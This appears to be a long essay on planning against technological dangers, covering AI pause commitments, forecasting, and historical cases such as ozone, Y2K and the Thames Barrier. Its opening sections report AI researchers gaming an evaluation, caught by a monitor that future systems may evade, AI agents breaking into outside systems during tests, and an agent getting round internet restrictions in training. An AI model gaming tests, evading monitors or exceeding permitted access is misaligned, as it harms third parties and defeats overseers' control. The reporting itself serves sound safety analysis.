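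In another trial, Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours improving an unfinished version of Claude Opus 4.8. It closed 65 per cent of the gap on an automated test of behaviour, close to the 72 per cent that Anthropic's full training achieved, though it had been working to raise scores on that same kind of test. Sonnet 5 was only slightly weaker than Opus 4.8 (the two scored 156 and 158 on an index of general ability), so the result gives little evidence about whether a model could supervise a far more capable one.

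A monitor found cheating in 39 of the 1,601 attempts. In most of these, the automated researcher had resubmitted an unchanged model in case random variation produced a higher score, and none of the 39 became a reported result. The monitor was itself a copy of Opus 4.8. Chen and colleagues warn that future systems may try harder to avoid detection.

The paper notes that the automated researchers need a test to aim at, so they cannot work on a problem that nobody has thought to measure. It also notes that some failures may appear only after an AI system has worked alone for days. This makes each experiment slow, so alignment could improve more slowly than capability. The study therefore supports using AI to fix known faults, but leaves open whether the fixes would still work in a much more capable system, which is the main question in Yudkowsky's argument.

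### The failures of 2026

In the summer of 2026, it emerged that AI agents at OpenAI and Anthropic had broken into other organisations' computer systems during tests. Anthropic later admitted that its pre-release audits "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present". It has since added tests for this behaviour, including a hacking exercise that the model can solve only by going outside the permitted targets.

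These failures gave both companies the kind of feedback that, according to the one-shot argument, will eventually stop being available. The failures were serious but repairable, which supports the view that smaller accidents will come before a large one. But Anthropic learned from the accidents and not from its tests, so it cannot safely assume that testing will reveal the next fault.

On 18 August, Axios reported that OpenAI had put a two-week pause on the training that prepares its latest models for release. In September, an agent got around restrictions on its internet access during training. According to the Associated Press, OpenAI then paused training of its latest models and said it would resume only when it was confident in additional safeguards. These decisions show that a leading company can pause temporarily without a law or treaty requiring it to. However, OpenAI itself decided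 when the danger was great enough to stop, and it will decide when the safeguards are good enough to resume.

### Promises to pause

Anthropic had tried to settle such decisions in advance. Its Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023 sorted AI systems into safety levels, modelled on the containment levels biologists use. A system that could substantially help someone make a biological weapon, for example, would require stronger security and stricter controls on its use. The company promised to pause training if its models became more dangerous before the required protections were ready. The policy had some effect. In May 2025 Anthropic applied its third level to Claude Opus 4 as a precaution, because it could not rule out that the model had reached the threshold.

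Version 3.0, which took effect in February 2026, dropped the promise to pause whenever protections were inadequate. Semafor and Transformer reported that Anthropic would no longer stop if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. The company argued that if careful developers stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace. It committed instead to publishing safety plans and regular risk reports.

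The argument about competitors is reasonable, but it applied equally in 2023. A conditional promise is most useful when it has become hard to keep, and Anthropic could rewrite this one on its own. The new version may describe more accurately what a company under competitive pressure will do, but it also gives outsiders less reason to expect a pause when one is needed.

Many people in the AI industry wanted outsiders to hold the companies to a common pace. In July 2026, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement signed by 1,171 employees of leading AI companies, asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of slowing automated AI research. On 12 September, Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, published an essay calling for a slower pace. According to Berkowitz (2026) in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, the four biggest AI laboratories had endorsed a slower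 pace within nine hours. Huamani and Chan (2026), in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, describe the obstacles as competition at home and abroad, the pursuit of profit and opposition from President Trump.

On 29 September Trump and six technology companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls and outside auditors, which no court can enforce. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that on 3 December the companies agreed to form internal teams and hire external auditors by the end of the year, and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027. They will also "aim" to have independent board committees review their compliance by that January date. The deadlines make it easier to see which companies are late, but each company will choose and pay its own auditor.

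### A six-week delay

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic would postpone the first and most expensive stage of training its next flagship model by at least six weeks, until January. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026) reports that no safety incident prompted the delay. Amodei said the company wanted stronger safeguards first and would wait longer if it was not satisfied by January. Smaller research projects are continuing, so AI progress will be delayed by less than six weeks.

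He also asked Congress for binding rules, including risk assessments before each new round of training, and for regulators who could block a dangerous release. He proposed an initial waiting period of about 60 to 90 days during which a company could not use a much stronger model to help build the next one. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, replied the same day, proposing instead to limit how far a superintelligence may exceed people and to raise the limit as safety methods improve.

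Both proposals need trigger points, but neither side has settled what to measure. Amodei left the threshold to regulators. OpenAI suggested tracking how accurately a model predicts text, but its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, conceded that laboratories calculate this in different ways. UA.News adds that OpenAI did not say what should happen to a company that exceeded the limit.

Critics accuse Anthropic of seeking rules that would protect it from smaller competitors. Amodei says the rules should cover only companies whose models are the most powerful or close to it, but nobody can check this without a threshold. The delay is also weak evidence that Anthropic will accept large losses for safety. Its shares rose 16 per cent that day, and Reed Albergotti, an editor at Semafor, argues that slowing down helps the laboratories because each new model costs so much more than the last.

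Even so, there is a good argument for a law. If competitors agreed among themselves to slow down, a court might treat the agreement as an illegal cartel, and OpenAI has asked members of Congress whether such an agreement would be lawful. A law could remove that risk and bind companies that prefer not to join. It could make a short delay fair among American companies, but it would not bind developers in China, so a long delay would also require an international agreement.

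### Stories about AI risk

Some scholars think predictions of catastrophe have distorted AI policy. In *The Stories We Govern By*, Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025) compare a MIRI statement calling for a global "off switch" for AI development, a manifesto by the investor Marc Andreessen, who wants AI to advance as fast as possible, and a statement by DAIR, an institute concerned with present harms such as bias and surveillance. They find that each text presents the future as nearly fixed unless people adopt its remedy. They argue that such stories make other policies look pointless, and they would rather have regulators watch what AI systems do and adjust the rules.

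Belsunces Gonçalves (2025), in *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence*, uses "deep hype" for promises so vague and distant that nobody can test them, which lets companies keep attracting investment. Warnings of extinction can serve the same purpose, because they make a company sound powerful and present its leaders as the people who should manage the danger. He notes reports that OpenAI and Microsoft defined AGI in one agreement as a system that earns at least $100 billion in profit.

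Both papers identify a real temptation, but their evidence is limited. Oldenburg and Papyshev studied one text from each group and say they do not know how these ideas reach policymakers. Belsunces Gonçalves offers a theory illustrated with public statements. Neither paper shows that a government adopted a worse policy because it believed a particular story. In the United States, warnings of catastrophe did not lock in the previous administration's main AI order, which Trump cancelled soon after taking office in January 2025.

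People who fear superintelligence can also reply that a warning can be true even if it is profitable. MIRI has little to gain from selling AI, and Yudkowsky and Soares want to shut the industry down. The claim that disaster will follow unless governments act is a conditional forecast, and people can test some of its premises before any disaster occurs. The warnings have also widened the choice of policies in some ways, by helping to put waiting periods and outside inspectors on the agenda. These measures would be useful even to a regulator who thought extinction very unlikely.

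The complaint that these claims are hard to test is stronger. Nielsen partly explains the difficulty by noting that any route to catastrophe a person can already describe in detail did not require a superintelligence to find. People who know of a plausible route also have good reason not to publish it. This excuses some of the vagueness, but someone giving a mistaken warning could offer the same excuse. Developers can reduce the problem by predicting particular failures in their next models and publishing the predictions before training begins.

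## How the plans failed, and what the successes had in common

Many forecasts of technological danger are decades old and can now be checked, unlike most predictions about superintelligence. The table compares the eight cases. Lead time is the interval from the first serious warning to the harm, or to the date when planners expected the harm. Reversibility is high if people could undo the plan after finding it mistaken.

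| Case | Lead time | Forecast | Feedback | Did the fix exist at the start? | Reversibility | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic bomb | 4 years | Right about the arms race | Little before the first Soviet test | Denaturing, which worked only in part | Low | Control failed; smaller treaties followed |
| Recombinant DNA | Months | Overstated the danger | Plentiful | No; it took almost two years | High | Research resumed, with no known epidemic |
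| Ozone | 11 years | Right chemicals, wrong place and size | Good but slow | For spray cans, not for most other uses | High | Near-total phase-out, slow recovery |
| Nuclear waste | Centuries or more | Impossible to check for most of the period | Good until closure | Only as a design | High until closure | Finland has a licence; Yucca Mountain stalled |
| Missile shield | None, since the missiles already existed | Real danger, too much hope for the shield | Tests of parts, never a real attack | No | Moderate, since rivals keep the weapons they build in response | No defence against a large attack |
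| Year 2000 problem | 29 years | Exact date, exaggerated damage | Plentiful | Yes | High | Few serious failures, some waste |
| Reflecting sunlight | Decades | Models agree on cooling, less on rainfall | Slow | The method, not the aircraft | High at first, low later | No programme yet |
| Artificial intelligence | Unknown | Often too slow on capability; catastrophe untested | Plentiful for present systems | No | Unclear | Undecided |

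The three clearest successes were recombinant DNA, ozone and the year 2000 problem. In all three, people got evidence about the danger or the response in time to use it, and they could change course easily. Only the year 2000 problem had a complete fix from the start. Accurate forecasting does not explain which plans succeeded. The Chicago scientists' forecast of the year of the Soviet bomb was close, but international control still failed. The biologists at Asilomar feared an organism that turned out to be nearly harmless, and the ozone chemists did not predict the Antarctic hole, yet both groups' warnings led to rules that worked well.

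Eight well-known cases are a small sample, and half of them are unfinished. Problems with good feedback may also be easier to solve, so good planning may have contributed less to the successes than it seems.

### Looking for foresight

AI Impacts' *Preliminary survey of prescient actions* (2020) describes a search for more people like Szilard, who acted on a severe and complex problem long before most scientists worried about it and with little to tell them whether their efforts were working. Rick Korzekwa, the researcher who did the scoring, spent about half an hour on each of some 20 leads. He rated them from 0 to 10 on seven criteria and took a weighted average:

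score = (20Y + 10F + 5C + 3N + 2S + 2V + 2E) / 44

Y reflects how many years ahead people acted, and F how little feedback they had. C reflects how complex a prediction they needed, N how novel the threat was, and S how specific their response was to it. V reflects how severe the threat was, and E how little concern other scientists showed. Y and F together make up about two-thirds of the score.

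Korzekwa found no clear case of prescient action other than Szilard's, which scored 7.24. The closest, at 7.11, was Alexander Fleming's 1945 warning that careless use of penicillin would breed resistant bacteria. A project to develop quantum-safe encryption scored 6.80, and the waste repository in New Mexico scored 6.02.

A high score means that people acted early and with little guidance, whether or not they were right. *The Population Bomb*, a book that wrongly predicted enormous famines, scored 5.99, ahead of the year 2000 repairs (5.76) and Asilomar (5.70). The scores are also one person's quick judgements. Korzekwa gave a low and a high estimate for each case, and the high estimate averaged 80 per cent above the low. On the high estimates, more than half the cases would have scored above Szilard, so the ranking means little.

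Korzekwa's finding about feedback is more useful. The average rating on that criterion was 3.8, and no case rated above 7, so people nearly always had some evidence to work with. Even the Swiss, who built mountain fortifications against an invasion that never came, could learn from other countries' wars.

AI Impacts offers two readings of this. Feedback may be common in nearly every kind of problem, in which case people preparing for advanced AI should expect some too. Or AI may be a rare exception, as the one-shot argument implies. The survey of past cases can't show which is right, because it can't include a failure that left nobody to record it. The AI break-ins of 2026 fit the first reading, but only for present systems.

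### Forecasts over decades

A better way to measure foresight would be to collect thousands of old forecasts and score them. Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, tried to do this for the charitable funder Open Philanthropy and concluded that we can learn very little from past exercises. Many forecasts were too vague to judge, such as the 1964 expert prediction of "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" by 2000, which didn't define such a machine. Forecasters rarely stated how confident they were, and often nobody had planned to check the results. Few studies compared the experts' forecasts with those from a simple method such as extending the current trend.

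Some of the precise forecasts he lists were quite accurate. One from 1980 put the world's population in 2000 at 6.35 billion, and the actual figure was about 6.1 billion. One from 1972 put carbon dioxide at 380 parts per million in 2000, about 10 too high. But population and carbon dioxide change slowly and steadily. Planners for dangerous technologies usually need to predict when a trend will break or something new will appear, which is much harder.

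*Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) scored forecasts that experts had made in 1988 and 1997 for the next 5, 10 and 25 years. Specialists beat generalists at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but not at predicting changes to national borders. Accuracy fell faster with time on subjects where expertise had given no advantage even in the short run. The results are evidence against the view that nobody can see 25 years ahead, but they are weak evidence because the samples were small, the measure of expertise was crude, and the forecasters had little time to think. The study also used slow-moving subjects, chosen to give the forecasters a fair chance.

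They also tested how much the scores depended on luck. The specialists' advantage would have been larger if Iran had built a bomb before 2022, and would have disappeared if there had been a nuclear war. Because forecasts can only be scored against what happened, a forecaster who gave a sensible probability to a disaster that was narrowly avoided looks worse than one who ignored it.

Another common mistake concerns the way small risks add up. If the chance of a disaster is f each year, and the years are independent, the chance of at least one in T years is:

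P = 1 − (1 − f)^T

A 1 per cent annual chance of nuclear war becomes 63.4 per cent over a century. People who add the yearly figures get 100 per cent, and those who average them get 1 per cent. A planner who averages will see little reason to act on a danger that is more likely than not to occur.

### Forecasts about AI

In 2015 the journalist Dylan Matthews went to a conference on effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited money, and wrote that the movement's worries about AI were a distraction. Matthews (2026), in *The AI people have been right a lot*, says he was wrong. He had assumed that if AI were about to become important, computer scientists, banks and insurers would be preparing for it. They weren't, and he now thinks they were bad at predicting or had little reason to try.

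Several of the forecasts he cites were too low. In 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, projected $520 billion in AI infrastructure investment for 2026, which many readers thought far-fetched. By spring 2026, spending was on course to reach $650 billion to $700 billion for the year. Two other forecasters, Ajeya Cotra and Peter Wildeford, were close on most of what happened in 2025 but expected AI companies to earn much less than they did.

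Matthews is not a neutral judge, since he now works for the funder that commissioned Muehlhauser's research and pays for much AI safety work. He also chose forecasters who had done well, although he mentions that the predictions of the Extropians, an earlier group of technological optimists, went badly wrong.

Some forecasts have predicted faster progress than occurred. AI 2027, a scenario published in April 2025, described AI systems taking over much of AI research within about two years. A comment on the AI blog Second Thoughts says that, by the AI 2027 forecasters' own estimate, the speed-up from AI had reached only 17 per cent of what they had expected by that point, although company revenue had reached 80 per cent of the expected level. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2025?* describes a senior employee at an AI company who came to expect general intelligence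 later, because models that had improved greatly at mathematics and coding still could not organise an event or book a flight. By January 2026, many people thought this was changing again.

People have underestimated AI's capabilities often enough that planners should take forecasts of rapid progress seriously. But someone can be right about how fast a technology will improve and still be wrong about whether it will cause a catastrophe, or about what would prevent one.

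### The population bomb

Paul Ehrlich, a Stanford biologist, began *The Population Bomb* in 1968 by declaring that the battle to feed humanity was lost. He predicted that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s whatever anyone did. Famines killed perhaps a few million people in that decade, mostly in places where war, bad government or poverty kept people from getting food. The world's population kept growing quickly, as Ehrlich expected, but harvests grew more than he had predicted.

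The American plant breeder Norman Borlaug had been working in Mexico since 1944 on wheat with short, strong stems, which could carry heavy heads of grain without falling over. India imported 18,000 tonnes of this seed in 1966. Its wheat harvest rose from about 12 million tonnes in 1965 to 20 million in 1970, as part of the Green Revolution. Indian farmers were therefore already growing the remedy when Ehrlich's book appeared. His defenders cannot easily say that his warning prevented the disaster, because Borlaug had started more than twenty years earlier.

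In his 1970 Nobel lecture, Borlaug called the Green Revolution a "temporary success" that could feed people for about three decades, and said it would not last unless population growth slowed. According to Do the Math's *Watching Population Bomb* (2024), annual growth did slow, from 1.8 per cent around 1988 to 1.25 per cent in 2005, and has recently averaged 0.85 per cent. The new seeds bought time, which is what Weinberg said a good technical fix should do. But they needed fertiliser and irrigation, so farmers without water gained less, and farmers in the state of Punjab now pump groundwater much faster than rain replaces it.

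The expectation of famine made harsh measures look reasonable. Ehrlich supported ending food aid to countries that seemed beyond saving, including India. He wrote that the United States should have pressed India to sterilise every man with three or more children, and called this "coercion in a good cause".

India had already tried a gentler technical fix, the intrauterine device that Weinberg admired. Fewer than a million women a year accepted one even at the peak, and side effects and poor medical care soon put others off. From June 1975 Prime Minister Indira Gandhi ruled under a state of emergency, suspending civil liberties and censoring the press. Doctors sterilised about eight million people in one year, most of them men. Officials had quotas, and some withheld wages or ration cards from people who refused. A later inquiry counted more than 1,700 deaths connected with the operations.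 Voters removed Gandhi's government in 1977, and public anger set back voluntary family planning for years.

India had promoted family planning since 1952, and foreign lenders had been urging it to do more, so Ehrlich's book did not cause this campaign. But officials who believed that famine was the alternative had less reason to count the harm they were doing. Censorship also kept them from learning how much people hated the campaign.

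### Millennial thinking

*Millennial tendencies in responses to apocalyptic threats* (Hughes, 2008) places modern fears of catastrophe in the much older tradition of millennialism, the belief that the present world will be destroyed and a perfect one will replace it. Hughes finds this belief in Christian and Buddhist prophecy, revolutionary socialism and predictions of superhuman AI. In a talk at the Future of Humanity Institute's *Global Catastrophic Risks Conference*, the Oxford scholar Steve Rayner similarly observed that prophecies of doom usually come with a demand for moral reform, and that modern, scientific warnings keep some of the same features.

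Hughes describes four ways this tradition can distort judgement. People may expect too much good or too much harm from the future, or decide that nothing they do will matter. They may also believe that one person, group or project has a unique role in saving the world. He thinks all four lead people to undervalue ordinary politics, and that those who find politics too slow may welcome authoritarian leaders or treat critics as enemies of humanity.

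The sterilisation campaign and the "pivotal act" that Yudkowsky described both fit part of this description. But Yudkowsky now campaigns for an international treaty, which would need the kind of collective action that Hughes says such thinkers neglect.

A belief can resemble a religious one and still be true. Hughes accepts this. His chapter appeared in Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), a collection about dangers that its contributors mostly took seriously, and he calls the fear people felt during the Cuban missile crisis "entirely warranted". Finding out whether a missile will be launched requires evidence about the missiles, and the psychology of the people who fear them is not much help. A forecast that resembles a religious belief does deserve a more careful check, especially if the forecaster offers only one remedy or cannot say what evidence would change their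 mind. Ehrlich's forecast at least had a date, so people could tell that it had failed.

Hughes also thinks apocalyptic fear can be useful. His best example is the year 2000 problem. He says anxiety about the millennium helped to overcome inertia, though he grants that the preparations may have cost too much. He is less sure that fear was useful in the case of bioterrorism. He argues that fear of an attack after September 2001 probably drew American money away from natural epidemics, which were more likely and could kill more people. Yet he also wondered whether governments feared epidemics too little, and the Covid-19 pandemic has since made that worry look justified.

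### Recurring failures

Planners who relied on one forecast have been both too pessimistic and too optimistic. Ehrlich would have cut off food aid to a country that was about to grow much more of its own food. DuPont made the opposite mistake when it let milder ozone forecasts slow its search for CFC substitutes. The oil company Shell did better by asking how it would cope with several possible futures. Rejeski and Olson report in *Has Futurism Failed?* that these exercises led Shell to diversify its oil supplies before the embargo of 1973–74.

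A sense of emergency can close off options. In 1946 the supposed choice between world control and ruin left little room for limited agreements.

At Reykjavik, Reagan based policy on an unproven missile shield. Relying on an unproven technology can seem to have no downside, because the loss may be an agreement that was never made. OpenAI's four-year plan for alignment also relied on an unproven technical fix, though the company never fully funded the plan.

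Some fixes solve only the part of a problem that people can easily measure. Reflecting sunlight could lower the world's average temperature, but the oceans would keep growing more acidic. In India, harvest figures showed the success of the new wheat but not the loss of groundwater.

People also neglect the upkeep that plans and foresight need. The drum in New Mexico burst because of a failure in routine packing, not in the salt that planners had studied for decades. In 1995 the US Congress closed its Office of Technology Assessment, which had studied new technologies for legislators. Rejeski and Olson say members suspected the office of liberal bias and of wanting to stop technologies instead of assessing them.

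Waiting for proof can do as much harm as trusting a bad forecast. While governments waited for someone to measure a loss of ozone, companies released CFCs that are still in the air. Planners cannot rule out both acting too late and acting on a false alarm. The negotiators at Montreal handled this trade-off fairly well because their first cuts were small enough to be worth making even if the danger had turned out to be modest.

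### Conditions for success

In several of these cases, scientists or companies acted before any government required it. Loke (2021), in *Case studies of self-governance to reduce technology risk*, looked for similar efforts, in which private groups cooperate to reduce a danger to other people. He spent an hour or two on each of 20 leads and found only six that seemed comparable to AI. He judged the physicists' secrecy of 1939–40 and Asilomar the most successful.

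He identified five conditions that seem to make such efforts more likely:

- an event or experiment has made the danger vivid
- the government looks likely to step in if nobody else acts
- the field is small
- journals or large customers can put pressure on anyone who refuses
- some respected scientists support the effort

Makers of synthetic DNA met several of these conditions. Four companies had 80 per cent of the market, and large drug companies, which bought much of the DNA, pressed the makers to screen their orders and customers. Nanotechnology had no alarming event, and private efforts to govern it achieved little. Not every condition is necessary, since Szilard had no threat of regulation to help him.

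These conditions help explain why people cooperate, but cooperation does not necessarily reduce the danger. The wartime secrecy helped keep American results from Germany, but it did not prevent the arms race that followed. Loke warns that several of his cases come from biology and that he cannot tell how much each condition mattered.

His list is discouraging for planners who look decades ahead. A distant danger has usually not yet produced a vivid event, and by the time it does, the field may have grown too large for its members to agree. The leading AI companies of 2026 are an unusual case. They are few, and the break-ins have made one kind of risk vivid, but the White House has given them little reason to fear strict regulation.

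The ozone treaty and the year 2000 repairs relied less on voluntary restraint, because binding limits and the threat of lawsuits gave companies a reason to act. Even the Asilomar rules soon became a condition of NIH grants. Loke finds that governments usually take over in this way, though not always with stricter rules. The US health department's guidance on screening orders for synthetic DNA was weaker than either of the standards DNA synthesis companies had already written.

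## Plans designed to be revised, and the dangers that allow no second try

The people who dealt with recombinant DNA, ozone and the year 2000 problem could all change course as evidence came in. Some scholars think governments should nearly always work this way. Lindblom (1959), in *The Science of "Muddling Through"*, imagined an official setting policy on inflation. The official following the textbook method would rank every relevant aim, such as full employment, reasonable profits and the protection of small savings, and rate every possible policy against the list. Lindblom thought this could work only for very simple problems.

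He argued that in practice officials compare a few policies that differ slightly from the present one, choose the one that looks best, and return to the problem when they see the results. They discover how much they value stable prices by deciding how much unemployment to accept to keep prices stable. People who disagree about values can still agree on a policy, and because each change is small, a mistake does limited damage.

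Lindblom admitted that this method could overlook an excellent policy that no series of small steps would lead to. In 1964 the Israeli policy scholar Yehezkel Dror added that it works only when present results are tolerable, the problem changes slowly, and the means of dealing with it stay much the same. A new technology can violate all three conditions. In 1945, governments had no earlier policy on atomic bombs to adjust.

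Collingridge applied similar reasoning to technology. He considered a decision easy to correct if people could discover a mistake quickly and cheaply, and undo its effects at little expense. He therefore wanted planners to consider the consequences of being wrong about a technology, and to keep several alternatives available. In later work he listed signs that a technology will be hard to correct: large units, long construction times, high capital costs and a need for special infrastructure. Nuclear power stations have all of these, but so does a tidal barrier, which keeps out no water until it is finished.

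The American political scientist Aaron Wildavsky described the choice as one between anticipation and resilience. *Anticipation Versus Resilience* defines anticipation as a central authority's effort to predict and prevent dangers before they do damage, and resilience as the ability to cope with unexpected dangers once they appear. Banning a drug is anticipation, while a biomedical industry that can develop drugs for new diseases provides resilience. Wildavsky usually preferred resilience, because preparations for one predicted danger may be useless against another, whereas wealth, knowledge and spare capacity help against many.

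Wildavsky did accept, in *Searching for Safety*, that society should sometimes try to prevent large harms, and he thought anticipation worked best where people could predict a danger well and knew how to stop it. Wildavsky and Weiner (1978) also argued in *The Prophylactic Presidency* that if people think the slightest error could spread and cause a catastrophe, they need to anticipate the difficulties from which they could not recover. When a danger is both impossible to recover from and poorly understood, prevention is badly needed, but planners are likely to aim it at the wrong thing.

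### The Thames Estuary plan

The Thames Barrier, a row of steel gates across the river in east London, has kept out storm tides since 1982. Its designers, using climate assumptions from the early 1970s, expected it to last until about 2030. The German development agency GIZ (2024) reports an estimate that any major change to London's flood defences would take 20 to 30 years. Planners therefore had to prepare for a replacement long before they could know how fast the sea would rise.

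The Environment Agency, which manages flood risk in England, published its plan for the Thames Estuary in 2012. According to the agency's *Thames Estuary 2100* (2016), the plan assumed that the sea would rise 90 centimetres by 2100 but could adapt to a rise of up to 2.7 metres. It used adaptive pathways, which are alternative sequences of measures that planners can speed up, slow down or switch between. Canada in Changing Climate's *Managing uncertainty in the appraisal of adaptation options for addressing sea-level rise* describes four packages of measures, with decision points that the planners fixed in advance.

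*Adapting flood risk management for an uncertain future* charts one pathway that begins with higher walls downriver. It then adds an improved barrier and raises the walls upriver twice, by half a metre each time. Much later, it ends with a barrage, a dam with locks for ships. Other pathways include a new barrier further downstream. Several pathways need the same early work on the walls, so the agency can begin that work before choosing a pathway.

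The Environment Agency monitors ten indicators, including sea level, the condition of the walls, the number of people at risk and public attitudes to flooding. It reviews these every five years and updates the whole plan every ten, according to its *Taking an adaptive approach*.

The clearest trigger point is an average of 50 barrier closures a year. Operators close the gates when a tide threatens to spill over the walls upstream. Frequent closures obstruct ships and leave less time for maintenance, which makes the gates more likely to fail. Higher walls upstream would let operators leave the gates open on more tides. The limit of 50 is partly a matter of judgement, since the older chart used 70.

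The agency can't just wait for the count to reach 50. The Environment Agency's *Thames Estuary 2100* (2021) shows that only three years up to mid-2020 had more than ten closures, although one of them, 2013–14, had exactly 50. It found no statistically significant increase over the whole period. A single stormy winter could therefore raise a false alarm, and by the time the average reached 50 it would be too late to start building. Planners instead estimate when a defence will stop being good enough and work backwards:

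decision date = date when the defence falls short − lead time

If the barrier will provide enough protection until 2070 and a replacement takes 30 years, the government must choose one by 2040. When sea level forecasts change, the agency moves its dates but keeps the planned wall heights, so someone rebuilding a stretch of riverside early knows how high to make the wall.

### What the first full review changed

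The agency finished its first full review and update in 2023.

| Measure | Deadline in 2012 | Deadline in 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Raise downstream walls | 2040 | 2040 |
| Raise upstream walls | 2065 | 2050 |
| Choose the future of the barrier | 2050 | 2040 |
| Have the new or improved barrier working | 2070 | 2070 |
| Raise upstream walls again | 2100 | 2090 |

At Southend, near the mouth of the estuary, the sea rose by an average of 1.4 millimetres a year between 1911 and 2018, but by 3.6 millimetres a year after 1990. The agency adopted the highest official British scenario, a rise of 1.15 metres between 1990 and 2100. Brand and Haigh's *Thames Barrier future closure numbers tool* describes a model that simulates many combinations of tides, storm surges and forecasting errors. Its results helped bring the upstream deadline forward by 15 years, partly because natural tidal cycles push closures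 well above the average in some years.

The review also reopened the choice of a future barrier, which had seemed nearly settled. In 2012 the Environment Agency favoured either upgrading the present barrier or building a new one at Long Reach, further downstream. Its *Major updates to Thames Estuary 2100 from 2012 to 2023* explains that the costs and benefits of the options now look much closer, so the agency has kept all of them open. Committing early would have ruled out alternatives that turned out to be about as good.

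The Environment Agency's *Managing future flood risk and Thames Barrier* lists seven options for the Thames estuary. According to the document, keeping them all open means the agency needs rights to land for each one until it chooses, in an estuary where land is in great demand.

The new dates may already be too late. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that senior officials had told ministers the barrier might need replacing between 2050 and 2060. According to the Greenwich Wire's summary of the report (2026), closures could reach 50 a year by 2035, and a new barrier would cost at least £20 billion and could take 30 years to build. On those figures, the government should have started by 2020 to be ready for 2050, and would have to start by 2030 to be ready for 2060. A choice made in 2040 would miss both dates, unless the government chose a much quicker upgrade.

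The agency can still correct this, because it intends to reassess the options by 2030. But the case shows how adaptive pathways can fail. They save money by postponing large commitments, which leaves less time to recover if planners underestimate how fast a danger is growing. The Thames planners also have the advantage of a sea that rises fairly slowly and that they can measure with a tide gauge, while few people preparing for a new technology have anything so easy to measure.

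### Rules that plan their own revision

In a study published in 2010, Lawrence McCray, Kenneth Oye and Arthur Petersen looked for the same approach in American environmental, health and safety regulation. They sought programmes in which officials had committed in advance to re-examining a rule and had also organised research to inform the review. They called this planned adaptation, and found only a handful of examples.

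US limits on fine particles in the air were among the best examples of rules designed to be revised. The law requires the EPA to review its main air-quality standards every five years, with advice from independent scientists. When the EPA set the first limit on these particles in 1997, industry disputed the studies behind it. Congress paid for more research, and an independent institute reanalysed the main studies and largely confirmed their findings. The EPA lowered the annual limit from 15 micrograms per cubic metre to 12 in 2012 and 9 in 2024. But it often missed the five-year deadline and acted only after somebody sued, and in 2025, under a new administration, it asked a court to strike down the 2024 limit.

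More recent evidence suggests that revision is still uncommon. In 2020 the US health department used software to examine its regulations and found that 85 per cent of those written before 1990 had never been edited, though some of these may not have needed changing. The department then adopted a rule under which most of its regulations would expire unless officials reviewed them regularly, but withdrew it in 2022 before it took effect. In April 2025 President Trump ordered several energy and environmental agencies to add expiry dates to many of their rules.

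An expiry date forces a decision but doesn't produce the evidence needed to make it. A useful rule can also lapse because an agency lacks the staff to review it. The scientific assessments that accompany the Montreal Protocol are a better model, as is the adaptive staging that American scientists recommended for nuclear waste, because both combine a required review with funding for learning.

### The vulnerable world hypothesis

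People can revise a plan only if they survive its first serious failure. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom compared invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls drawn so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed), but the urn may contain a black one, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Bostrom thought humanity had avoided a black ball mostly by luck.

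Nick Bostrom asked readers to imagine that Szilard had found an easier way to release nuclear energy, such as passing an electric current through metal between two sheets of glass. Anyone could then have destroyed a city. Even if only one person in a million wanted to, that would have been thousands of people. In reality, the material for a bomb is difficult to make, but nobody knew that before physicists did the research.

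Bostrom hypothesised that, if technological development continues, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". By this he meant a world with little ability to stop crimes before they happen, no reliable way to solve global problems, and a wide range of human motives. He defined devastation as the death of at least 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade. He did not claim to know that the hypothesis was true.

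He considered four kinds of remedy. The first was for governments to restrict technological development. He thought stopping it altogether would be impractical and extremely costly, and that it was more realistic to delay dangerous inventions and speed up protective ones. The second was to try to reduce the number of people who want to cause destruction, though a few would remain. The third and fourth were very effective preventive policing and strong global governance. To show how far such policing might have to go, he described a "high-tech panopticon" in which everyone wears a device with cameras and microphones, software looks for suspicious behaviour, and officers intervene.

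Bostrom recognised that such a system could make tyranny much easier. The economist Bryan Caplan had described this risk in 2008, in the same collection as Hughes's chapter on millennialism. Caplan argued that past dictatorships had been weakened partly because their subjects could see that people in rival countries lived better. A totalitarian world government would have no rivals, and better surveillance could help it survive. He guessed there was a 5 per cent chance that such a government would arise in the next thousand years and last at least another thousand.

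That figure has little evidence behind it, but the argument is serious, because a permanent tyranny would also allow no second try. A government that could watch everyone could easily silence people who reported its mistakes, as Indira Gandhi's censorship did during India's sterilisation campaign. Limited measures are easier to defend. Inspectors already track uranium, and many DNA makers screen their orders, neither of which requires watching the whole population.

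Bostrom's argument is most persuasive when misuse would follow discovery almost immediately. Bombs made from metal and glass would give no useful warning, but a mirror bacterium would probably take years of specialised work, much of it visible to funders and suppliers. Someone can therefore accept that the urn contains a black ball and still prefer gradual measures against a particular danger.

### A choice between acting and waiting

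A simple example separates the main points in dispute. Suppose a government can remove a danger now at a cost of 10. It thinks there is a 0.2 probability, p, that the danger is real. If it waits and a warning comes in time, it can still remove the danger for 15. If no warning comes, it loses L. With w as the probability of a timely warning, the average cost of waiting is:

p × [15w + (1 − w)L]

When w is 0.9 and L is 100, waiting costs 0.2 × (13.5 + 10), or 4.7, which is less than half the cost of acting now. If L is 1,000, waiting costs 0.2 × (13.5 + 100), or 22.7, and acting now costs much less. The two choices cost the same when L is 365.

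| Chance of a timely warning | Cost of waiting if L is 100 | Cost of waiting if L is 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 11.5 | 101.5 |
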